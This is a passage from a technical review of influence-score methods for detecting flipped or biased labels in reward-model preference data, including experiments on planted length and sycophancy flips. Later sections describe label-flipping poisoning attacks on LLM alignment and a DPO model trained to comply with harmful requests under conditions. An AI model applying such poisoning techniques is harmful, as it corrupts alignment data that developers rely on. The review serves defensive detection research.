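$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i v_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(v_i v_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \Big(I - \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\Big).$$

The equality on the right is the Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard result for inverting a matrix built from a single vector. Within one layer, the score of comparison $k$ becomes

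$$I_k = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g^\top v_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(g^\top v_i)(v_i^\top v_k)}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\Big).$$

The term $g^\top v_k$ measures how well the comparison's gradient matches the trusted gradient. The sum subtracts some of that match where many other comparisons have gradients in the same direction.

The swap is exact when all the gradients are the same and inaccurate when they differ. Suppose every gradient has length 1 and lies along one of three perpendicular directions, with 90% of the comparisons pushing along the first, 9% along the second and 1% along the third, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The table shows how far the same push moves the weights in each direction, with the distance in the most common direction set to 1.

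| Share of comparisons pushing in this direction | Exact inverse | DataInf | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 9.1 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 1% | 45.5 | 9.1 | 1 |

DataInf captures the difference between common and uncommon directions but barely separates uncommon directions from rare ones. A bias that affects most of the labels would get nearly the right correction, but a fault that appears in 1% of comparisons would get a score about a fifth of what it should be, relative to the rest.

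Kwon and colleagues prove that the error from the swap grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA. They tested it on four text-classification tasks with LoRA ranks of 1, 2 and 4, using RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for an exact calculation. DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact scores than did those from the identity matrix or LiSSA, an older iterative method. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose. The "exact" scores also used the gradient products and separate layers, so the test measures only the error from the swap. Min and colleagues used rank 16, which has four times as many parameters per layer as rank 4, loosening the bound sixteenfold. They note that the bound is a worst case and the actual error may be much smaller.

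### Leaving the Hessian out

With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the score is $-g^\top v_k$. This is proportional to how much the trusted loss would change if the finished model took one more small step of plain gradient descent on comparison $k$. It is not the same as the effect of giving the comparison more weight throughout training, because one extra step doesn't account for how the other comparisons would counteract the change.

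The evidence conflicts on how much accounting for curvature matters in practice. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ranked the same comparisons by conjugate gradients and by gradient dot product, which ignores curvature. The two methods agreed strongly on which comparisons were worst, but their agreement on which were best was close to chance. This fits poorly with their suggestion that curvature matters most for harmful comparisons, because the rankings should then differ most at the harmful end.

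In one case, DataInf did much worse than using no Hessian at all. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, hid 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 conversations and used several methods to find them. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the toxic examples are ranked nearer the top and would be below 0.01 for a random order. The plain gradient method, which uses no Hessian, scored 0.631. DataInf scored 0.152 and took almost four times as long. The two methods were close on a second task, tracing facts to the examples that stated them. These tests used ordinary language models, not reward models, but they are a reason not to assume that an approximate Hessian always beats none.

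Many researchers also divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, does this to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating. It would also help in DPO, where long answers tend to have large gradients. But the gradient for a comparison is $-(1-p)\nabla m$, so dividing by its length removes the factor $1-p$. As with the score for relabelling, memorised flips would rise in the ranking, and so would correct comparisons that happen to oppose the trusted set.

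### Compressing the gradients

DataInf avoids computing the Hessian but still uses every training gradient twice, first in a weighted sum of all the gradients and then in a dot product with that sum. Each gradient in Min and colleagues' model takes 160 megabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 terabytes. Without that much storage, DataInf has to compute every gradient at least twice.

Since the formula uses the gradients only in dot products, Min and colleagues keep a short summary of each gradient that nearly preserves those products. They use a method called OPORP, for "one permutation, one random projection", in three steps:

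1. Shuffle the 41,947,136 numbers of the gradient into a random order.
2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability.
3. Cut the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 numbers each and add up the numbers in each bin.

The shuffle and the signs are the same for every gradient. The bin totals take up 256 kilobytes, a 640th of the original size.

Adding gradient entries together with random signs preserves dot products on average. For example, the short gradients $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (2, -1)$ have a dot product of 5. Suppose both entries of each gradient go into one bin. If the two random signs are equal, the totals are 4 and 1 (or −4 and −1), with a product of 4. If they differ, the totals are 2 and 3 (or −2 and −3), with a product of 6. The average is 5. In general, the product of two totals contains the wanted terms, such as $a_1 b_1$, and unwanted cross terms,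 such as $a_1 b_2$. Each wanted term is multiplied by the square of a sign, which is always 1. Each cross term is multiplied by the signs of two different entries, whose product is −1 as often as +1, so the cross terms tend to cancel.

With 65,536 bins, the remaining error for two nearly perpendicular gradients is typically about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 1/256, of the product of their lengths. A cosine similarity of 0.1 would come out between roughly 0.096 and 0.104. The error could easily change the sign of a similarity of 0.002, but a comparison with so small a similarity has little influence in either direction.

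The compressed gradients for 100,000 comparisons take up 24.4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Computing and compressing them took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores with a trusted set of 1,000 comparisons then took 92.3 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The time per comparison was 0.40 seconds with compression and 1.04 seconds without it. Most of the difference comes from computing each gradient once instead of twice.

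Keeping the summaries also makes it faster to try a different trusted set. A developer only needs to compute the gradients of the new trusted comparisons, which would take about seven minutes for 1,000 of them at the same speed, and then the scores, which would take another minute and a half. DataInf without stored gradients would have to process the training data again.

### Scores without gradients

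Zhang and colleagues found even the gradient dot product too slow. Scoring 5,000 training pairs against 3,000 trusted pairs took 9 hours and 58 minutes with Llama-3.2-1B on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. Their table of timings gives the gradient speeds in seconds per pair but mislabels them as pairs per second. It lists 4.71 and 4.35 for this model and 1.55 and 1.44 for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which would make the larger model faster if the label were right. The 3,000 trusted gradients took 3 hours, 55 minutes and 32 seconds, or 4.71 seconds per pair, and the other three figures also match as seconds per pair. The table's figures for the forward-pass methods are correctly labelled as pairs per second.

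A forward pass runs the model on a text to get its output, without computing a gradient. Zhang and colleagues propose two proxies for influence that need only forward passes. Both proxies follow the paper's sign convention, in which a high value means that the pair is helpful.

The loss difference is a pair's loss under the main model minus its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the trusted set. If the losses are 0.69 and 0.50, the difference is +0.19, meaning that training on the trusted set made the pair's label more plausible. To relate this difference to influence, suppose the auxiliary model differs from the main one by a small gradient step on the trusted loss, $-\eta g$. The pair's loss then falls by about $\eta\, g^\top v_k$, which is the dot-product score multiplied by a constant. A real auxiliary model is trained for many steps, so the match is looser.

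An even simpler score is the implicit reward margin, the margin $m$ that DPO already assigns to the pair, which requires no trusted set. The rationale is that a pair the model already ranks correctly usually updates the model in the same direction as other sound pairs.

The loss difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the gradient-based scores on Qwen3-0.6B, and the margin reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang and colleagues also used these proxies to select pairs with middling values, and measured how much the selections overlapped with the one from gradient scores. The overlap was between 0.60 and 0.70 with either proxy alone, and between 0.70 and 0.78 with both together. However, two random selections that each keep 60% of the data overlap by 0.60 on average, and the main experiments in the paper keep between 52% and 64%. If the selections in this test were of similar size, much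 of the overlap would be due to chance.

A more basic weakness of the margin is that it can't reveal a bias the reward model has learned, because it is computed without trusted labels. If most labelers favour long answers and the model learns to do the same, it will give a large margin to every pair in which a longer, worse answer won, and these pairs will look valuable. The loss difference can expose this bias because its auxiliary model learns from trusted labels.

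The proxies are nevertheless very fast, as the next table shows. It divides the total time by the number of training comparisons.

| Method | Model | Training and trusted comparisons | Total time | Seconds per training comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf (Min and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 100,000 and 1,000 | 28.8 hours | 1.04 |
| DataInf with compression (Min and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 100,000 and 1,000 | 11.1 hours | 0.40 |
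| Gradient dot product (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 5,000 and 3,000 | 10.0 hours | 7.18 |
| Gradient dot product (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | 5,000 and 3,000 | 3.3 hours | 2.37 |
| Both proxies (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 5,000 and 3,000 | 5 minutes | 0.06 |
| Both proxies (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | 5,000 and 3,000 | 2 minutes | 0.02 |

The proxy times exclude training the auxiliary model. The gradient times also depend on far more than the method. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler formula on a model an eighth the size, yet took several times longer per comparison than Min and colleagues did with DataInf. Computing gradients for all the weights instead of just the LoRA weights, using longer answers, or processing without batches could each explain part of the difference. The 120-fold gap between gradients and proxies is therefore specific to one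 implementation. Calculating a gradient usually takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so better code could probably close much of the gap.

Kachler and colleagues save time in a different way, by training a small model to imitate the scores. They compute LoRA gradients of Qwen3-4B for a sample of texts, then train an encoder with 68 million parameters to turn each text into a list of 512 numbers, which takes up 2 kilobytes. They train it so that the cosine similarity between two lists matches the similarity between the two texts' gradients. The encoder scored examples 35 times faster than a gradient method on the same 4B model, and 18 times faster than one on a 1.7B stand-in. The time saved made up for the training after 7,100 to 25,000 examples, depending on the method the encoder replaced.

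The encoder did much worse on kinds of text that it had not seen in training. Preference data would pose another difficulty, which Kachler and colleagues did not test. Reversing a label leaves both answers unchanged but reverses the comparison's gradient. An encoder for reward models would therefore have to produce opposite outputs for two nearly identical inputs, and one that mostly captures the topic of a text would miss the flipped labels.

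### How faithful are the estimates?

Compression appears to do little harm to detection. Min and colleagues used DataInf with and without compression to detect labels they had flipped themselves. For flips favouring long answers, the AUC was 0.794 without compression and 0.800 with it. For flips favouring sycophantic answers, it was 0.715 without compression and 0.711 with it.

They also report the correlation between the two sets of scores, but their table must contain a mistake. The correlation between two lists of numbers is the same whichever list comes first, so each bias should have a single value. For sycophancy the table gives 0.93 in both rows, but for length it gives 0.94 in one row and 0.54 in the other. The 0.94 is more likely to be correct, because it is close to the sycophancy value, it fits the small error expected from 65,536 bins, and Min and colleagues describe the scores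 as very similar. The matching AUCs don't show which value is correct, since two detectors can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

Agreement with DataInf only shows that compression preserves DataInf's scores, including any errors. Min and colleagues had no exact influence scores for the 8B model because nobody can compute them at that size, so they judged the approximate scores by how well they detect bias. This is reasonable for someone who wants a detector, but it leaves open whether a score predicts what would happen if a developer removed the comparison and retrained the model.

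For neural networks, influence functions may not estimate the effect of retraining. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, they approximate the "proximal Bregman response", which is how the trained model changes when one example is given extra weight and a penalty keeps the model close to its present parameters and predictions. Retraining from the start has no such penalty, so it can produce a quite different model. A developer can still use the score to decide which comparisons to read, but should not treat it as a forecast of the retrained model's loss.

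Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores by retraining small GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data. They tested three treatments of the Hessian, including plain gradient similarity, on grammar and factual knowledge. High-scoring examples were, on average, relevant to the model's output, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact being tested, and the proportion that did varied between the two settings. If the same holds for reward models, a comparison that strongly raises the reward for long answers need not contain a long answer.

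The choice of optimiser causes further error. Influence formulas that follow the course of training usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the cost of this mismatch. They left one example out of a single training step, ran the rest of the training as before, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. These are the rank correlations for Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions:

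| Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the formula raised the correlation by at least 74% at every learning rate, and both formulas were more accurate at lower rates. At the highest rate, though, even the corrected scores correlated only weakly with the true values. These results are more relevant to the gradient dot product and the loss difference, because the argument for each relies on a step of plain gradient descent. They do not apply directly to conjugate gradients or DataInf, which describe the trained model rather than how training reached it.

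Chance also affects the scores. Two training runs on the same comparisons in different random orders produce slightly different reward models, and a comparison may look harmful in one and harmless in the other. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothesis testing to estimate, from a single training run, whether an example's effect stands out from the random variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reliably found poisoned examples planted to steer the model's opinions, although these were instruction-tuning examples, not comparisons. Without a similar check, a developer with scores from one reward model can't tell how many of the top hundred comparisons would still be there after another run.

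## How accurately do influence scores find planted corruptions?

Min and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether influence scores can find deliberately reversed labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, like Zhang and colleagues, judged their scores by how well models trained on the selected data performed, which doesn't show how many discarded comparisons had wrong labels.

### Planting the two biases

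For each bias, Min and colleagues drew 15,000 helpfulness comparisons at random from Anthropic's dataset. To plant a length bias, they took 20% of the comparisons and made each label favour the answer with more tokens, as if one labeler in five judged by length alone. The longer answer had already won in about two thirds of these 3,000 comparisons, so those labels didn't change. The other 984 labels, or 6.56% of the 15,000, were reversed, and only these count as corrupted. In the held-out data the shorter answer won 43% of the time, which would give about 1,290 reversals. Min and colleagues don't explain why there were fewer.

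For sycophancy, Min and colleagues used comparisons between answers from later models, because models that have had a lot of RLHF flatter users more. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (highly biased towards the user's opinion), and the two ratings were averaged. Where the chosen answer was less sycophantic than the rejected one, but by under 1.5 points, they reversed the label. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 625.

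That rule may contain a misprint. The ratings are whole numbers, so a gap below 1.5 is at most 1, and such pairs should be common. In the held-out data, the less sycophantic answer won in 16% of comparisons. A minimum gap of 1.5 would fit the 4.17% figure better than a maximum. If the printed rule is right, the planted flips involve answers that hardly differ in sycophancy, which would make them hard for any detector to find.

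The ratings are also noisy. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers by hand and compared their scores with the language models' scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 between models and people and 0.40 between the two people, which Min and colleagues describe as similar. They had tried several wordings of the rating prompt and kept the one that correlated best with human ratings, so 0.32 may be slightly too high. Some answers that count as sycophantic in this experiment would not look sycophantic to a person.

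The researchers chose the trusted sets using the same measurements they used to choose which comparisons to flip. The length set has 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the shorter answer won, and the sycophancy set has 171 comparisons in which the answer with the lower sycophancy rating won. Each set therefore opposes the bias the researchers planted. A developer with a real dataset would have to suspect the right bias before building such a set.

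### Influence scores against simpler detectors

Min and colleagues trained one Llama-3-8B reward model for each bias. They computed influence scores with DataInf and compressed gradients, then compared the resulting rankings with four simpler ones.

Confidence ranks comparisons by how improbable the reward model finds the recorded label, which is the factor $1-p$ from the influence formula on its own. Entropy measures how undecided the model is between the two answers. It is the same whichever answer the label favours, so it doesn't directly indicate which one the label should favour. The other two methods use the model's internal activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a training comparison lies from the average trusted comparison, allowing for how much the trusted comparisons vary, and the nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to the $k$-th closest trusted comparison. Min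 and colleagues chose the layer for both methods, and the value of $k$, by the best AUC on the planted flips. This gave the two baselines some advantage, because a developer wouldn't know which labels were corrupted and couldn't tune this way.

| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
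| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

For each planted flip, precision is the share of planted flips among the comparisons from the top of the ranking down to that flip. Average precision is the mean of these values. A random order scores about the base rate. Influence scores reach 3.6 times the base rate for length and 2.9 times for sycophancy, while entropy and nearest neighbours barely beat a random order on sycophancy.

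With this many flips, the sampling error in each AUC is about 0.01, so influence clearly beat these four baselines on these two reward models. Retraining the reward models could change these figures by an unknown amount.

The lead over confidence comes from the rest of the formula, which compares the direction of each training gradient with that of the trusted set. Confidence and entropy don't use a trusted set, so they contain no information about which bias to look for. Another weakness of the length comparison is the reward model's low reported accuracy. Min and colleagues report accuracy separately for held-out comparisons where the shorter answer won and those where the longer one won. The average, weighted by group size, is 47%, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on the unaltered labels reaches only 49%. Either these figures contain an error or the model learned very little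 that carried over to new comparisons. If it learned very little, its low confidence in a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong, and a better reward model might make confidence a much stronger baseline.

An even simpler detector, missing from the table, flags every comparison in which the chosen answer is the longer one. It catches all 984 planted length flips, since the chosen answer is longer in each of them. If the training data resemble the held-out data, where the shorter answer won 43% of the time, the rule also leaves about 39% of the clean comparisons unflagged, for an AUC of about 0.69. If the shorter answer instead won 33% of the time, as the number of flips implies, the AUC is about 0.64. Either figure is higher than all four baselines, and the rule doesn't need a reward model. Influence scores still do better, at 0.800, so they reflect more than which answer is longer.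 But their lead over this rule is 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.18 over the best baseline in the table.

### How many comparisons would a person have to read?

Min and colleagues also report what share of the clean comparisons stays unflagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the flips. It is 66.4% for length and 48.9% for sycophancy. The size of the reading list follows from that:

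| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flips | 984 | 625 |
| Flips caught (80%) | 787 | 500 |
| Clean comparisons | 14,016 | 14,375 |
| Share of clean comparisons flagged | 33.6% | 51.1% |
| Clean comparisons flagged | 4,709 | 7,346 |
| Total flagged | 5,496 | 7,846 |
| Precision | 14.3% | 6.4% |

A reader going in random order would have to read 12,000 comparisons to find 80% of the flips. Ranking by influence scores reduces this by 54% for length and 35% for sycophancy. At one minute per comparison, finding 80% of the length flips takes about 92 hours instead of 200. Ranking by confidence would mean reading about 9,700 comparisons for length and 10,600 for sycophancy. Flagging every comparison with a longer chosen answer, then reading the flagged ones in random order, would take between 7,600 and 8,900 comparisons to reach the same 80% for length.

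These figures are for a thorough search. A developer with a small budget would stop much nearer the top of the list, where precision is usually higher. Three of the four comparisons that Min and colleagues show as most harmful in the length experiment were planted flips. In the sycophancy experiment, only one of the four was a planted flip, though the chosen answer also sided with the user in the other three.

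Those three illustrate a problem with the word "clean", which means only that the researchers left the label alone. The original labels have errors too. When people reread 100 random comparisons with their original labels from the length data, they disputed 13 of the labels. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 14,016 clean comparisons are also wrong, nearly twice the number of planted flips. The share of the length list with a wrong label is 25% if the detector flags these errors at the same rate as other clean comparisons, and 41% if it finds them as often as the planted ones. The lower figure is the safer guess, because many natural errors have nothing to do with length, and some favour a short answer that is worse.

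Some of the planted flips aren't errors, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. If 13% of the original labels were wrong, around 130 of the 984 flips corrected one. A perfect AUC on this test would therefore be undesirable, since it would require ranking those corrected labels as harmful.

### Language models as detectors

A developer could instead ask a strong language model to check the labels. Min and colleagues tried this with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each model three worked examples, then a conversation and two answers, and asked it to choose the more helpful and honest answer. Because a model gives one verdict per comparison instead of a score, it has a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate. They therefore compared each model with the influence detector at the same false-alarm rate. Influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length flips than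 GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not improve its results.

The researchers asked the language models about helpfulness. The instructions didn't mention length or sycophancy, although the researchers had chosen examples in which the concise or less sycophantic answer won. The influence detector, by contrast, used hundreds or thousands of trusted comparisons targeting one bias. This difference is especially odd for sycophancy, because the same two language models had produced the ratings that decided which labels to flip. Asking them for those ratings again would have found nearly every flip, though such a test would be circular. The prompt printed in the paper also lists the chosen answer first. If Min and colleagues kept that order throughout, any tendency of the language models to favour the first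 answer would have made them miss some flips.

Answer order does affect newer judges. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four language models in both orders on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. When a judge picked the same answer both times, its verdict matched the reference in 60–69% of pairs, depending on the judge. When its choice changed with the order, its verdict in the original order matched in only 47–51%. The usual way to find these unstable verdicts is to run every pair twice, which doubles the number of runs. The paper's method predicts them from the judge's internal activations during the first run, and for all four judges this worked better than predicting without activations.

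*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tests the closest thing to a fair prompt for length bias, which tells the judge to ignore length and position. A small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations did better than this prompt when both had the same 256 human labels. On a set of adversarial pairs, the judges' stated verdicts were right only 53% of the time, while a language model trained on the classifier's labels did almost as well as one trained on the true labels. A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain much of the information needed to spot a bad label.

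Developers now also use judges more carefully than Min and colleagues did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives language models the same guidelines as its human annotators and up to eight labelled examples for each comparison. Its later rounds included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both with web search. None of these projects measured how many planted length or sycophancy flips a judge finds, and nobody appears to have repeated Min and colleagues' comparison with a 2026 model. Their result against GPT-4o is two model generations old and is weak evidence of how well a current model with a good prompt would do.

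An experiment by Wu provides a good reason to show a judge the two answers without revealing which one the labeler chose. Fifteen language models chose between two answers, and an experimenter then pressured them to change their choice. Among the thirteen models with a clean protocol, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The experiment tested resistance to pressure, not the ability to find wrong labels.

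### Random, systematic and deliberate corruption

Random flips should be the easiest to find without knowing anything about the fault. Their effects partly cancel, so the reward model learns mostly from the correct labels and assigns lower probability to the flipped ones. For a rough estimate of how well margins alone can identify flips, suppose the margins on correctly labelled comparisons are normally distributed and the model ranks 70% of these comparisons correctly. Reversing a label changes the sign of its margin, so ranking by margin gives an AUC of about 0.77, or 0.71 if the model ranks only 65% correctly. This assumes that the model hasn't memorised the flipped labels.

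*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports a figure in this range, though it did not test influence scores. During training, this version of DPO standardizes each comparison's margin with a running mean and standard deviation, then converts the result into three weights that sum to 1, for whether the label looks correct, reversed or too close to call. With 20% of the labels flipped, the weight for "reversed" averaged 0.47 on flipped comparisons and 0.20 on the others, and its AUC as a detector was 0.731. The method adds almost no training time because it reuses numbers that DPO already computes. Cho and colleagues warn against reading the AUC as accuracy in correcting labels, because the comparisons they did not flip contain natural errors.

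The confidence baseline in Min and colleagues' length experiment also relies on the margin, and its AUC was only 0.616. This lower AUC is consistent with systematic flips being harder to detect from the margin, but the two experiments also differ in data, models and training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Reward models also keep working under a lot of random noise, which helps a detector that depends on them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 with clean training labels to 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary. But in *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model fell to random performance at 50% noise. These results probably conflict less than they appear to, because an arbitrary choice between two labels is right half the time. Making half the labels arbitrary therefore leaves about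 75% of them correct, while flipping half leaves 50% correct, so the labels carry no information. Both papers measure damage to the reward model, not how well individual flips can be detected.

Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, where people disagree more. Margins on these prompts are small, so a reversed label is barely more surprising than a correct one. Tests on random flips will therefore overstate how well a detector finds real mistakes. Wu found that wrong labels did the most damage on these same small-margin comparisons.

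Systematic bias is harder to notice because the model learns it, so a label that favours a long, poor answer stops being surprising. But the biased labels all push the model in the same direction, so a trusted set that opposes the bias can expose them together. This is why influence scores reached an AUC of 0.800, compared with 0.616 for confidence. The wrong trusted set has the opposite effect, and the AUC fell to 0.202 when the trusted comparisons were ones that longer answers had won.

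Random and systematic faults can be hard to tell apart by their effects. Wu found that reward models relied more on length as more labels were randomly flipped. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped, so a reward model's preference for long answers doesn't prove that any labeler preferred them.

Wu also tested whether a whole dataset can be recognised as corrupted. The test compared several reward models trained on the suspect data with several trained on clean data, and it detected random flips at every rate tested, down to 10%. The method requires a clean version of the dataset, which developers rarely have, and it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

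In deliberate corruption, someone chooses which labels to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that a malicious annotator who can change labels but not texts can often produce the same reward function with fewer flips than a naive attack would use. It also cites earlier experiments in which existing defences gave limited protection. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats attacks with a limited number of flips as a separate problem from annotators' random mistakes, and proposes training methods that tolerate the flips instead of trying to find them.

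If an attacker flips fewer labels, each flip must have a larger effect to achieve the same result, which should push it up the influence ranking. But precision is worse when corrupted labels are rarer. Suppose an attacker flipped 75 of 15,000 labels, and the detector worked exactly as well as it did for length. Catching 60 of the flips would mean flagging about 5,100 comparisons, with a precision of 1.2%.

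Attacks that affect only certain prompts are a bigger danger. If the trusted set contains nothing like those prompts, the flipped comparisons may barely change the loss on that set, and their scores will be close to zero however much harm they do elsewhere. A developer who has already seen the bad behaviour can build a trusted set around it, but this won't reveal problems that nobody has noticed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes this approach with a language model trained with DPO that complied with harmful requests under certain conditions. It takes 150 prompts, deliberately marks the harmful answer to each as chosen, and looks for training comparisons whose gradients point the same way. The suspect comparisons are the ones that *help* the model on these 150 examples, so the sign of the score is the reverse of the usual one.

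### Benchmarks for cleaning preference data

The broadest comparison of cleaning methods, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), does not include influence scores. It tested 13 ways to clean preference data on four public datasets. Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, trained Llama-3-8B on it with DPO, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better within each column.

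| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove what GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove the smallest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove what most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse what most of six reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

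Yeh and Li got the best results on all four datasets by removing the comparisons whose labels a committee of six existing reward models disagreed with. They also tried removing the comparisons with the smallest margins. This is close to Min and colleagues' confidence baseline, except that the margins are averaged over eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. The results were mixed, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal rates for each dataset. Models trained on a dataset are likely to learn a bias that runs through all of it, while a committee of outside models may not share that bias.

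Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained with and without cleaning. They counted ties as successes, so a method that changed nothing would score above 0.5. The many rates between 0.5 and 0.7 are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

The benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels each method found, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can measure neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so their results can't be compared with Min and colleagues' AUCs. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee disputed and 50 that it accepted. Many of the disputed ones had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, and neither label would be right.

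## How does the choice of trusted comparisons change what is found?

The trusted set defines what counts as harm, so a comparison that is harmful under one set can be helpful under another. In the two-feature example, the flipped pair became helpful once the trusted pair had a longer chosen answer. The effect was just as strong in a real reward model. When Min and colleagues scored the training data from their length experiment against several trusted sets, the AUC ranged from 0.800 to 0.202.

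### Concise and verbose trusted sets

The length experiment used 6,121 held-out comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The 2,629 in which the chosen answer had fewer tokens became the "Concise" set, and the other 3,492 became the "Verbose" set. The sycophancy experiment used 1,071 held-out comparisons. The chosen answer was the less sycophantic one in 171 of these and the more sycophantic one in 150. The other 750 are in neither set, presumably because the two answers had the same average rating.

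Min and colleagues describe the chosen answers in the Concise set as both helpful and short, but they sorted the comparisons by token count alone. The only evidence that an answer is helpful is that the original crowdworker chose it. The sorting rule also made the detector's task easy. Every planted length flip began as a training comparison in which the crowdworker had chosen the shorter answer, which is also the condition for entering the Concise set. The detector therefore had to find comparisons of the same kind as the trusted ones, but with their labels reversed.

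The Concise set gave an AUC of 0.800 and the Verbose set gave 0.202. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.800 into 0.200, so the two sets ranked the flips in almost opposite ways. If the scores mainly measured quality, both sets should have made the flips look harmful, because the crowdworkers preferred the chosen answer in both. Min and colleagues suggest that the influence scores might respond more to verbosity than to quality.

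The full set of 6,121 comparisons did better than the Verbose set and worse than the Concise set, and Min and colleagues say that it could still detect the flips. This is some evidence that the scores respond to more than length. The longer answer won in 57% of the full set, so a score that responded only to length should have treated the flips as mildly helpful. When the two kinds of pair are mixed, their effects on length largely cancel, leaving whatever they have in common, which could include quality. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a trusted pair counts for more if the model predicts it badly or if its gradient is large.

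### Does the score find bias, or only length?

Min and colleagues do not report results for two simple baselines, flagging every comparison whose chosen answer is longer and ranking comparisons by how much longer the chosen answer is. The first rule's estimated AUC is 0.69 if the shorter answer won 39% of the clean comparisons, as the held-out data suggest, and 0.64 if it won 28%, as the number of flips implies.

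The same percentages show how much the influence scores add to the rule. Let $s$ be the share of clean comparisons that the shorter answer won. The AUC is then a weighted average:

$$0.800 = s\,A_{\text{short}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{long}}$$

Here $A_{\text{short}}$ is the chance that a flip scores higher than a clean comparison won by the shorter answer, and $A_{\text{long}}$ is the same chance for clean comparisons won by the longer answer. Since $A_{\text{short}}$ can't exceed 1, $A_{\text{long}}$ must be at least 0.67 if $s$ is 39%, and at least 0.72 if $s$ is 28%. So even among comparisons that the longer answer won, where the simple rule doesn't help, the influence scores separate flips from clean labels fairly well.

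It is less clear how they do it. In this group, the flips are the comparisons where the original crowdworker preferred the shorter answer. A score that tracked quality would separate them from the clean comparisons, but a score that tracked the size of the length difference might too. Anyone with the data could test this in minutes with a baseline that ranks comparisons by length difference, which could do better or worse than the simple rule. For example, if crowdworkers choose the longer answer more often when the difference is large, the clean comparisons will have larger differences than the flips, and the baseline will rank the flips too low.

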